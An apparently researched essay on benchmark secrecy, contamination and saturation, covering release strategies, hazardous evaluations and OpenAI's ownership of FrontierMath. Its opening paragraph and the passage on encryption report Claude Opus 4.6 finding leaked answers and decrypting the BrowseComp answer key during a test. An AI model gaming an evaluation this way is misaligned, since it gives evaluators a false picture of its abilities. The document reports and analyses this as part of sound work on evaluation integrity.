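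Evaluators have a better chance of catching a model that finds leaked answers during a test than one that saw them in training, because the transcript records what the model did. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in Claude Opus 4.6's best BrowseComp run. When it blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. But the check depends on spotting every case, and Anthropic's first search had missed these 11.

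### Whether private benchmarks last longer

If secrecy prevents developers from tuning models to a test, private benchmarks should take longer to saturate. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* examined this and five other possible influences on saturation. The researchers collected benchmarks from 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, added often-cited ones from research papers, and kept 60 text-only benchmarks with usable leaderboards.

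To measure saturation, they take the scores of the top five models, written as fractions. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth-best and n the number of questions, the uncertainty in the gap between the two is

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n].

The saturation index then compares the gap with this uncertainty:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = e^(−R²).

S is 1 if the top five models have the same score, and close to 0 if the gap is much larger than the uncertainty.

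On MATH-500, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. With 500 questions, SE is 0.034, so R is 0.01 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 0.30 and S is about 0.92.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth model (percentage points) | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 |
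| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 |

The researchers call a benchmark highly saturated if its index is 0.7 or more. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

The number 29 depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual calculation of uncertainty divides by n, but the researchers divide by √n so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. Dividing by n would lower the index for MATH-500 from 0.92 to about 0.14, which they would class as low. Across all 60 benchmarks, the ranking would stay similar (correlation 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks would stay in the same category. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

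Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. In a combined analysis, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the formula, since more questions make the standard error smaller and so lower the index.

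Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer than others of similar age. Multiple-choice tests did no worse than open-answer tests. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

The researchers found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. They reject the idea that public benchmarks saturate faster and conclude that hiding the test data does not seem to prevent saturation. But they compared 56 public benchmarks with only four private ones.

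Four cases are too few to support such a firm conclusion. If secrecy halved the chance of saturation from 50% to 25%, at least two of the four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and the private group would look no better than the public one. Even if none of the four had been saturated, that would happen by chance about 6% of the time if secrecy had no effect. The result shows that private benchmarks can become saturated, but secrecy could still have a large benefit.

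Private and public benchmarks may also differ in ways other than secrecy. Evaluators may be more likely to hide a test that they expect developers to target. If so, comparing the two groups would underestimate how much secrecy adds to a benchmark's durability.

Saturation also doesn't measure how quickly AI improves. The index compares five models at one moment. If all five gain 20 points in a year and stay close together, the index may hardly change. On LiveBench the top models were almost tied at about 79%, which could mean that they all had the same weaknesses, the test was noisy or progress had stalled. A private benchmark can saturate simply because models have learned the subject. The study therefore can't show whether publishing test problems speeds up AI progress.

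### What readers lose

When test problems are public, readers can check them for faults, as OpenAI did with SWE-Bench Pro. Over eight months, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that led the company to stop recommending the benchmark. Software first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them, with a researcher making the final decision, and five software engineers reviewed each task separately. The researcher, working with the agents, judged 200 tasks to be broken and the engineers 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is faulty.

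A score of 80.3% means that models were passing some of the broken tasks. Some of these tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. In others, a model may have guessed an unstated requirement or known the original fix. Outsiders could not have discovered any of this if Scale AI had kept all the tasks private.

Secrecy can also hide bias in grading. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) raises a concern about companies that sell training data to developers and also rank their models on private tests. Even an honest company might favour its customers' models, because the experts who wrote the training examples may prefer answers in their own style when they grade.

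Bansal and Maini simulated this with GPT-4o in place of one company's experts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of another's. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and they trained a copy of the same Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two trained models' replies to about 800 new questions. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7% of the time, but Claude preferred that same model only 39.1% of the time.

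GPT-4o's choices put its own student model 7 points ahead on the chess-style Elo scale, and Claude's put its own 81 points ahead. If the rankings were private, someone who saw only one would get a very different picture from someone who saw only the other. The experiment can't show which judge was closer to the truth, and human experts may be less partial to their own style. The bias also matters less for benchmarks whose questions have a fixed answer, such as 200. But if the questions and replies are secret, readers can't check for this bias themselves.

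Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's questions and answers private while publishing its design, including what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The College Board does this with the SAT, keeping current questions secret but publishing detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Publishing the design would help readers notice that a test of "general intelligence" consists mostly of programming, but it would not reveal a wrong answer key or a software test that requires a function name missing from the description.

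### Hiding both the model and the test

Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot relies on a sealed environment to hide both the problems and the weights. In one possible design, the developer and the evaluator first agree on a program that gives the problems to the model, grades the replies and releases only the results. A processor with protected memory loads this program and produces a signed fingerprint of it, which both sides can check against the version they agreed on. The developer then sends its encrypted weights, the evaluator sends its encrypted problems, and each gives its decryption key only to the protected program.

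This largely removes the need for a promise not to record the questions, but both sides have to trust the maker of the processor and check the program carefully. It also doesn't prevent leaks through the scores. A developer that can run 1,000 versions of its model and see each result can learn about the hidden answers, just as a Kaggle entrant can, so the evaluator still needs to limit the number of runs or use something like the Ladder. Tests that require open web access are also hard to run in a sealed environment.

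Readers outside the evaluation also need some assurance that the secret problems are good. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called PeerBench, which exists as a prototype. It runs models in a sealed environment on problems from an encrypted reserve. Before a test, the problem writers publish a hash of each question and answer. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. After the test, the organisers reveal a random selection of the problems, and anyone can use the hashes to check that nobody altered those problems once the results were known.

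A hash would not reveal that 233 is the wrong answer to the invented problem, because it shows only that 233 was in the answer key from the start. Reviewers would have to find the mistake after the problem became public. PeerBench therefore retires a fixed share of its problems in every round, publishes them for review and gives less weight to contributors whose problems are poor. As a result, the evaluator has to keep paying for new problems, and developers get a regular supply of well-made old ones to train on.

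## What evaluators publish and what they withhold

An evaluator can usually publish part of a benchmark and withhold the rest. For example, it can publish the questions but not the answers, or only the scores. Some parts are useful to readers but not very useful to developers, so it makes sense to decide on each part separately.

### What each part gives away

Publishing a benchmark's problems lets readers judge whether it tests what its name suggests, but it also lets developers train on those problems or pay a supplier for similar ones.

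Readers need the solutions to find errors, such as the 233 in the answer key of the invented problem about multiples. How much the solutions help a developer depends on the type of problem. A developer that has only the question about multiples can run its model many times and take the most common answer, but this doesn't work for a long proof, which has no final number to compare. First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, tests AI on problems from unpublished research. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem in lattice theory that took two mathematicians four to five months of work. A developer that receives the proof along with the question doesn't have to do that work.

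Outsiders who have the grading code can find faults like those in SWE-Bench Pro, where some tests required details missing from the task description. But a developer can use the problems and a working grader together as a training environment, or study the code for ways to pass without solving the problems.

Scores on long tasks depend on the agent's tools, so other evaluators can't reproduce a result without them. These tools can also be valuable beyond the test. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra alone and inside ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that calls several models many times and checks their work. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven of ten problems for $36, and ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888. First Proof published ProofCouncil's code, so any developer can now copy the method. If evaluators published tools built for a hacking test, criminals could use them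 to attack real targets.

Transcripts show how a model got its score. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes software that uses AI to search transcripts for cheating. Reading a model's full answers can also reveal faults that don't show in its score. First Proof's referees found that several AI solutions to a geometry problem reused the wording, and even the labels, of an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it.

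However, publishing a transcript usually reveals the problem and often a solution. Successful transcripts are also good training examples, as SWE-Gym showed. In a test of cyberattacks, they may amount to instructions for carrying out an attack.

Publishing only a total score reveals the least. Scores on individual problems are more useful to readers, who can check whether a few broken questions produced the result, but they also show a developer more precisely where its model fails. Readers also need to know how the evaluator ran the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), argues that evaluators should disclose enough for others to interpret their results accurately. Settings such as the number of attempts reveal almost nothing about the problems, so there is little reason to hide them. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI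 evaluation* describes a shared format for reporting scores and a public database of more than 22,000 results.

### Release rules in use

Full publication works best when nobody knows the answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, and four other models scored zero. Training on these problems would teach a model very little, because almost every attempt would fail. But a problem stops being a good test once someone publishes a solution.

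Most benchmarks have known answers and need more protection. The simplest is a canary string, a unique marker that the evaluator puts in every test file so that developers can filter those files out of their training data. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, includes one. The method works only if developers run the filter and the marker stays with the questions. If someone copies a question into a forum post without the marker, the filter misses it. BIG-bench, an earlier collection of more than 200 tasks, also had a canary string, but OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 report that parts of BIG-bench had ended up in the model's training data.

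Encryption offers some protection even if the evaluator publishes the password next to the file. Software that gathers web text will collect only meaningless characters, while a researcher can unlock the file in seconds. OpenAI released BrowseComp this way, but Claude Opus 4.6 worked out how to decrypt the answer key during a test. To prevent that, the evaluator would have to keep the password private.

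An evaluator can also use a licence to forbid or discourage training on its test problems. Scale AI took the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro from projects with "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to share it on the same terms. It expected companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons. A licence is hard to enforce when outsiders can't see the training data, and it doesn't deter a developer that doesn't know the files are in its training data.

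METR releases some of its tasks in full, publishes short descriptions of others, and lets researchers ask for access to more. When researchers have to ask, the evaluator knows who has a copy. But handling requests takes staff time, and the evaluator controls who can read the tasks closely enough to criticize them.

Many evaluators publish some problems and keep the rest private. ARC Prize has released 1,000 training puzzles and 120 evaluation puzzles for ARC-AGI-2, and it also has semi-private and private sets. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions with answers, and its creators, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, keep a held-out set. The public questions have helped outsiders find mistakes. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it examined.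 Outsiders can't check the held-out set this way, though it may well have similar errors.

Some evaluators accept that problems will leak and replace them on a schedule. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), RealMath automatically collects theorems from papers posted after the tested models' training data ends, and its creators intend to refresh the questions periodically. This works only where new problems are easy to obtain. RealMath draws more heavily on fields such as probability and statistics, whose theorems more often have a short answer that software can grade. Scores from different editions are also hard to compare, because one set of theorems may be easier than the next.

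### First Proof's delayed release

First Proof uses delayed release, making everything public soon after the test. Daniel Spielman of Yale University, one of its founders, told Scientific American that nearly all papers about people using language models came from the companies that make them, and that this looked a bit like advertising.

On 6 February 2026, Spielman and ten other mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. Their proofs were each about five pages or less and had never appeared online. The mathematicians posted the answers in encrypted form, which fixed them before anyone had seen an AI system's attempt, and made them readable a week later.

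Abouzaid and colleagues point out that a question can't be used again once it is public, and that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable ones a year. The questions also weren't completely secret before their release. The group tried about 20 candidate questions on Google and OpenAI models with data sharing turned off, but Google still kept the conversations for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

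The results were also hard to interpret. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some of the submitted solutions were almost impossible to check, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done on its own. The organizers changed the rules for the next round.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When problems became public | Before testing | After testing | After testing |
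| Who ran the AI systems | Anyone | The organisers | The organisers |
| Who judged the solutions | Informal online discussion | About 30 expert referees | 30 expert referees |
| Transcripts or logs | Requested from participants | Published | Published |

For the June round, problem authors could try their questions only on models available with zero data retention. That ruled out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the four systems in the final test, so the organisers couldn't check in advance whether it could solve the problems easily. Two candidate problems were dropped at this stage because the models found existing results that led quickly to an answer.

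The organisers tested the four systems between 28 May and 1 June and published everything on 10 June. A company that recorded the questions would have had them less than two weeks before everyone else. A short delay makes a leak much less harmful, so the evaluator doesn't have to rely as much on a company's promise.

For First Proof, Abouzaid and colleagues accepted only systems built on publicly available models and required entrants to allow the release of all outputs, logs and code. These terms exclude secret models and methods, so First Proof measures the abilities of systems the public can use. Companies may have stronger systems internally.

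In October, OpenAI's model and ProofCouncil each solved two more problems than in June. Some of the gain may be because the new problems were easier, and two out of ten is a small change. Using the same problems each time would make the results easier to compare, but the problems would have to stay hidden between rounds.

The published material is also useful to developers. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) links to the human proofs, the AI solutions, the referee reports, the logs and the source code. The referee reports could be especially valuable for training, because experts explain in them exactly where an AI proof goes wrong. In June, referees often complained that the models wrote out routine steps in detail but skipped over the hardest ones. But ten problems every few months is very little compared with the nearly one million tasks used to train Beam, so First Proof probably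 does more to inform mathematicians than to speed up AI.

### Hazardous test content

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests skills that could cause severe harm, such as those used in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons. If its problems leak, they may themselves help someone do harm, whereas a leak from an ordinary benchmark mainly makes its scores less trustworthy. Even a multiple-choice answer key can be hazardous if it shows which of four laboratory methods works.

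One solution is to write questions that are safe to publish. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), led by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has 3,668 public multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge or topics closely related to it, and experts filtered out sensitive and export-controlled material. Because the questions are public, researchers can also use them to test methods for removing hazardous knowledge from a model.

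*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists WMDP among the tests that developers commonly use to compare a new model with one they already consider safe. A clearly lower score is some reassurance, but a high score is harder to interpret because WMDP's filtering removed the questions that would show most directly whether a model could help with a weapon.

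The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions, many with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, and its partners kept the harder material in the test and share the test only with AI developers and selected researchers. The group reported in 2025 that expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions matched to their specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. The result attracted attention because it suggested that a model could outperform specialists at troubleshooting experiments. But the low expert average could mean that the questions are very hard or that some answers in the key are wrong. Other virologists reviewed the questions before the test, but the public can't repeat that review.

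Scores on individual questions can be informative even if the questions stay private. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a report from the research institute RAND, used item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a common version of the theory, the information a question provides about a model is

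I = a²p(1 − p),

where p is the model's chance of answering correctly and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. If two questions have the same a, one that a model has a 50% chance of solving provides about 13 times as much information as one it has a 98% chance of solving.

Ellison and colleagues found that researchers can no longer learn much about current models from many biology tasks. A set of harder tasks is still informative, and recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks. An evaluator could publish the less informative tasks without weakening its test, provided they are harmless, but readers would learn little about the tasks that matter. The tasks readers would most like to check probably also have the most hazardous content.

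Under one proposal, developers would share their hazardous tests privately with other developers, governments and outside evaluators, and publish a small, roughly random sample with transcripts. Suppose 10% of a test's answers are wrong and the developer publishes 20 randomly chosen questions with their answers. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If only 2% of the answers are wrong, the chance falls to about 33%. A small sample can therefore reveal a badly made test but will often miss occasional errors.

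The calculation assumes that every question is equally likely to appear in the sample. In practice the developer would leave out the most dangerous questions, so readers could learn little from the sample about the quality of those questions. Private reviewers would have to check them, and the public would need a reason to trust the reviewers. Even so, a small sample and a private review are much better than a score alone.

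### Conference and government rules

Academics often want to publish their benchmarks at conferences, which may decide how much they have to release. The evaluations and datasets track at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, lets authors keep a private held-out set, but they must describe it, and the public part must be the paper's main contribution (NeurIPS, 2026). Once a paper is accepted, its authors must make their dataset public by the deadline for the final version, or the conference may remove the paper.

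NeurIPS also requires authors who submit a benchmark suite or test environment to release the code, because reviewers can't judge the submission without it. These rules give academics a strong reason to publish material they might have preferred to keep private, and make it hard for anyone whose career depends on conference papers to build a test that stays mostly secret.

NeurIPS permits controlled access only as an exception. Restricting access must serve the public good, as with sensitive medical data, and the access procedure must be quick, open to a large part of the public and likely to last for many years. NeurIPS may reject a paper without review for misuse of the exception. VCT would have trouble meeting these conditions because its restrictions are meant to keep most of the public out.

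The rules also discourage licences that forbid training. NeurIPS recommends open licences that allow reuse, and asks for the most open licence possible when a stricter one is unavoidable. The same track welcomes training datasets and reinforcement learning environments. Researchers who submit a training dataset have to show that it improves results on some evaluation, so the conference treats usefulness for training as a merit.

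In January 2026 NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, released draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described the guidance as voluntary and invited comments until the end of March. The guidance covers how to choose and run benchmarks, and how to analyse and report the results.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document advises outside evaluators to inspect test questions by hand where possible, and notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of contamination. An evaluator that uses someone else's private benchmark may be unable to inspect its questions, and the network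 doesn't rank one concern above the other.

NIST keeps the test data secret in its own testing programme, which began in summer 2026. According to NIST's *FAQs*, developers can volunteer models for testing, at first in quantum devices, genomics and video. NIST publishes the results but protects the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive but unclassified government material. It hides the data to keep the scores valid, not to slow AI down, and says the public will gain from faster AI innovation.

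### Test security in psychology

Psychologists have dealt with similar problems for much longer. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires its members to make reasonable efforts to protect "test materials", including manuals and questions. Under the code, psychologists generally release "test data", such as a patient's scores and answers, if the patient agrees. A page that contains both the questions and the patient's answers counts as test data, so releasing it can also reveal the test. AI evaluators face the same difficulty with transcripts.

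In 2009 James Heilman, a Canadian emergency doctor, put all ten Rorschach inkblots on Wikipedia, in an article that also described common responses. Many psychologists objected that people who had seen the images and the usual answers could no longer take the test properly. Two of them complained to Heilman's medical regulator, and the test's publisher considered legal action. The images stayed online, and defenders of the article replied that the copyright had expired and that the images had already appeared elsewhere.

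Professional rules could not prevent this, because Heilman wasn't a psychologist and Wikipedia had not agreed to them. AI evaluators have even less protection, since no professional body can discipline them for leaking a test. But an AI evaluator with enough money can write new problems, while psychologists can't easily replace the inkblots, because decades of research cover how people respond to those ten images. AI evaluators also need to replace their tests more often. Most patients will never read the Wikipedia article, but a leaked test that enters a model's training data can affect every copy of that model.

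## Company ownership of test problems: FrontierMath

A developer that owns a benchmark's problems can see them without a leak. OpenAI owns the core of FrontierMath, the set of very hard mathematics problems it commissioned from Epoch AI. The public learned this in stages, and learned the full terms only after OpenAI had used the benchmark to promote a new model.

### From commission to disclosure

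OpenAI commissioned 300 problems from Epoch AI, which recruited more than 60 mathematicians to write them. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark on 8 November 2024. Every problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that software could check and that a model had less than a 1% chance of guessing. Specialists typically needed hours or days to solve one. None of the six models Epoch AI tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

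Epoch AI published five sample problems and kept the rest private. The mathematicians signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to email the problems or use online editors. Most of them reportedly believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Some heard that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI did not say which one. The paper presenting the benchmark did not mention OpenAI.

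On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, against a previous best of 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's involvement became public the same day, when a fifth version of the FrontierMath paper included a sentence thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The sentence did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the solutions.

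In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI objected publicly, and Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, apologised. He said that Epoch AI should have made openness with the mathematicians a condition of the deal. Epoch AI later gave a fuller account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Under the contract, it needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI in public. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. This explains why the paper didn't name OpenAI. But Epoch AI had always been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, so the contract doesn't explain why many of them weren't told.

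### What the contract gave each side

| | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the 300 problems | Owns all of them | Owns none |
| Problem statements | Has all of them | Has all of them, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share them |
| Solutions | Has all but 50 | Has all of them, with the same limit on sharing |
| Test results | Can test its own models whenever it likes | Can test any company's models and publish the scores |
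| OpenAI's role as funder | Decided when Epoch AI could make it public | Needed OpenAI's permission to make it public |

The 50 withheld solutions belong to a held-out set, which Epoch AI planned to use for independent checks. Its early statements about this set were inconsistent. Besiroglu first described it as unseen by OpenAI, while Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said his team was still developing it. In its fuller account, Epoch AI then said OpenAI would receive the 50 problem statements without the solutions.

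Withholding only the solutions does little to protect easy problems, but it protected FrontierMath more in 2024, when models rarely reached the right answer. OpenAI could still have hired specialists to solve the 50 problems, though each would have taken hours or days of work.

The promise not to train on the problems was separate from these terms, and Besiroglu described it as a verbal agreement. Several critics urged Epoch AI to get it in writing, but one of the mathematicians doubted that this would help much, since outsiders can't check what a company trains on and people often train on test data without noticing. A written promise would at least have let a whistleblower show what OpenAI had agreed to. It could also have specified whether OpenAI was allowed to use the problems to guide its research, which a ban on training doesn't settle.

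### What prior access allows

A developer that never trains on a test problem can still use it for hill-climbing, by keeping whichever version of a model scores best. OpenAI can do this with its own copy of FrontierMath, while other developers have to wait for Epoch AI to test a model. Epoch AI lists 16 FrontierMath runs of ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI carried out itself and Epoch AI graded.

A developer can also use the problems to decide what training data to collect. If a model fails most of the algebraic geometry questions, the developer can buy more training problems in that field or have mathematicians write variations on the questions the model failed. With worked solutions, a developer could also test whether its automatic grader recognises a correct argument as well as a correct final answer. A company that can run the test privately knows its score before it decides whether to announce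 it.

This kind of access was probably of little use while models scored 2%. A 2% score on 250 problems is five correct answers, so luck would hide most differences between two versions of a model. The problems become much more useful for research once models can solve a fair share of them, as later OpenAI models could.

OpenAI denied using the problems in any of these ways for its early reasoning models. Nat McAleese, one of its researchers, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to steer work on o1 or o3. The denial goes further than the verbal promise because it covers choosing versions and steering research as well as training. The timing makes it plausible, since Epoch AI was still collecting problems in the autumn of 2024 and OpenAI announced o3 in December. But outsiders can't verify the denial, and it doesn't cover any later model.

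*'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". He wanted OpenAI to disclose its business arrangement with Epoch AI, any advantage this gave it over competitors, and whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly. McAleese's statement answers the question about training, if readers believe it. The contract itself gave OpenAI an advantage over competitors, whether or not OpenAI used that advantage for o3.

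### What a 50-problem check can detect

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* reports that Glazer promised to test o3 on held-out problems that OpenAI had not seen, and called the plan "airtight". Epoch AI would choose these 50 problems at random from a larger batch that it produced in the usual way. Random choice makes the comparison fair, but so few problems give only a rough measurement.

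If a model has a chance p of solving each of n problems, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.25 and n = 50, the standard error is about 6 percentage points. A model whose true solve rate on such problems is 25% would therefore score between 13% and 37% about 95% of the time.

To look for memorised answers, Epoch AI would compare the score on the 50 held-out problems with the score on the other 250. When scores are around 25%, the difference has to reach about 13 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Suppose a model scores 25% on the 250 problems but would have scored 18% without memorised solutions. The comparison would detect the difference only about one time in six. If the model would have scored 10%, the comparison would detect the difference about two times in three. Measuring a 25% score to within 3 points would take about 800 held-out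 problems, more than twice as many as the whole benchmark contains.

The check also reveals very little about the other uses of access. If OpenAI picked the version of a model that did best on the 250 visible problems, that version would probably also do somewhat better on the other 50, because they are the same kind of problem. The improvement would be real, but OpenAI's competitors would not have had the same chance to make it.

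### The released o3 scored about 10%

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch AI published its own results on 18 April. In Epoch AI's tests, o3 scored about 10%, which was lower than OpenAI's December figure, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. The smaller o4-mini scored higher.

Epoch AI offered several possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold or more computing power for each answer. The problem set had also grown, from 180 problems in the version OpenAI used to 290 in Epoch AI's.

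The new problems alone probably can't explain the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all 180 problems and o3 had solved the same 45 again, it would have scored almost 16% even if it had failed every new problem.

The model and its settings had changed as well. In December OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said that the result above 25% came from "aggressive" use of computing power. According to Candid.Technology, OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had since optimised o3 for cost and everyday use. On another benchmark, ARC Prize measured 76% for the December model, o3-preview, under a limit on computing power and 88% without one.

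The results OpenAI published in December included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. But the company's announcement highlighted 25%, and customers who expected that score from the released model would have been disappointed.

The April score is also modest evidence against memorisation. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch AI's test, and a model that had memorised them should have scored far above 10%. But this applies only to the released model. The result also combined all 290 problems rather than comparing scores on visible and held-out problems, which would have tested the December score.

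### Was the money worth the terms?

Epoch AI argues that a benchmark of this size needed a large sponsor. One reader used Epoch AI's job advertisements to estimate the cost of FrontierMath at $400,000 to $2 million. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for a pilot, and Epoch AI approached several other potential funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI also provided technical expertise. Epoch AI adds that industry sponsors help a benchmark have more impact in the field. FrontierMath became a common measure of mathematical ability, including for OpenAI's competitors.

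These are good reasons to accept a company's money, but they don't justify every condition attached to it. OpenAI could in principle have paid for the problems without owning them, without keeping the solutions from its competitors, and without deciding when the public learned of its role. It might then have paid less, or nothing. In hindsight, Besiroglu thought Epoch AI should have negotiated harder, at least over disclosure.

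Some of the people who wrote the problems would probably have refused to work for OpenAI, and others may have accepted lower pay because they thought they were helping a nonprofit. Critics who worry about faster AI progress also complained that people who hoped to warn the public about dangerous capabilities had instead given a leading developer a test to optimise against. One commenter thought the benchmark was still good for the world because it informed the public, but agreed that Epoch AI had been wrong to keep its arrangement with OpenAI quiet.

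Besiroglu also argued that developers benefit greatly from clean tests, and said that OpenAI had fully supported the held-out set. Glazer believed the December score was legitimate, since OpenAI had no reason to mislead itself about its progress. This argument from incentives is fairly strong against deliberate training on the answers, because a company that did so would lose a useful measuring tool. It is weaker for a score in a launch announcement, because a high score also brings publicity. It doesn't apply to choosing between model versions, since that is one of the main things a developer wants a clean test for.

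### Later tiers and a corrected answer key

The original problems became Tiers 1 to 3, which range from undergraduate level to problems for advanced graduate students. OpenAI then commissioned Tier 4, a smaller set of research-level problems. Epoch AI told contributors more this time. It stated on the website for a competition among mathematicians to write the best Tier 4 problem that OpenAI was the funder and would have access to all but the held-out problems. Epoch AI has also promised to disclose such agreements to the public, and to contributors before they start work.

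By 2026 Epoch AI was publishing exact figures on OpenAI's access. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had exclusive access to all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and to the solutions of 237. In Tier 4 OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions, so Tier 4 is better protected than the earlier tiers. Epoch AI also began to report scores separately for the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had and those it didn't, including in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

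| OpenAI model and problem set | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. The 10-point gap on Tiers 1 to 3 is consistent with either no benefit from access or a large one, because the 95% range for the difference is about −5 to +25 points. On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI couldn't see, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. The most likely explanation is that those 20 problems happen to be easier. Both models were tested on the same problems, so their results aren't independent checks.

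FrontierMath had more errors than first estimated. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from a second review of a random sample that about 1 in 20 problems had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI said in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The revised version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI also says that OpenAI paid for a data audit of FrontierMath in 2026.

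Private ownership had made these errors harder to find. Only Epoch AI, its reviewers and OpenAI could read most of the problems alongside their solutions, and other mathematicians could check only the few public ones. The errors can help show whether a model has seen the answer key, though, because a model that gives the same wrong answer as the key probably has.

Exclusive access has not kept OpenAI ahead of its competitors. In mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI may still have benefited from its access, since nobody knows how GPT-5.5 would have done without it.

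OpenAI retook the lead in September, when it reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems left in Tier 4. If the score is based on those 41 problems, the model missed at most one held-out problem, so memorised solutions can't account for the result. Tier 4 now has too few unsolved problems to measure much further progress.

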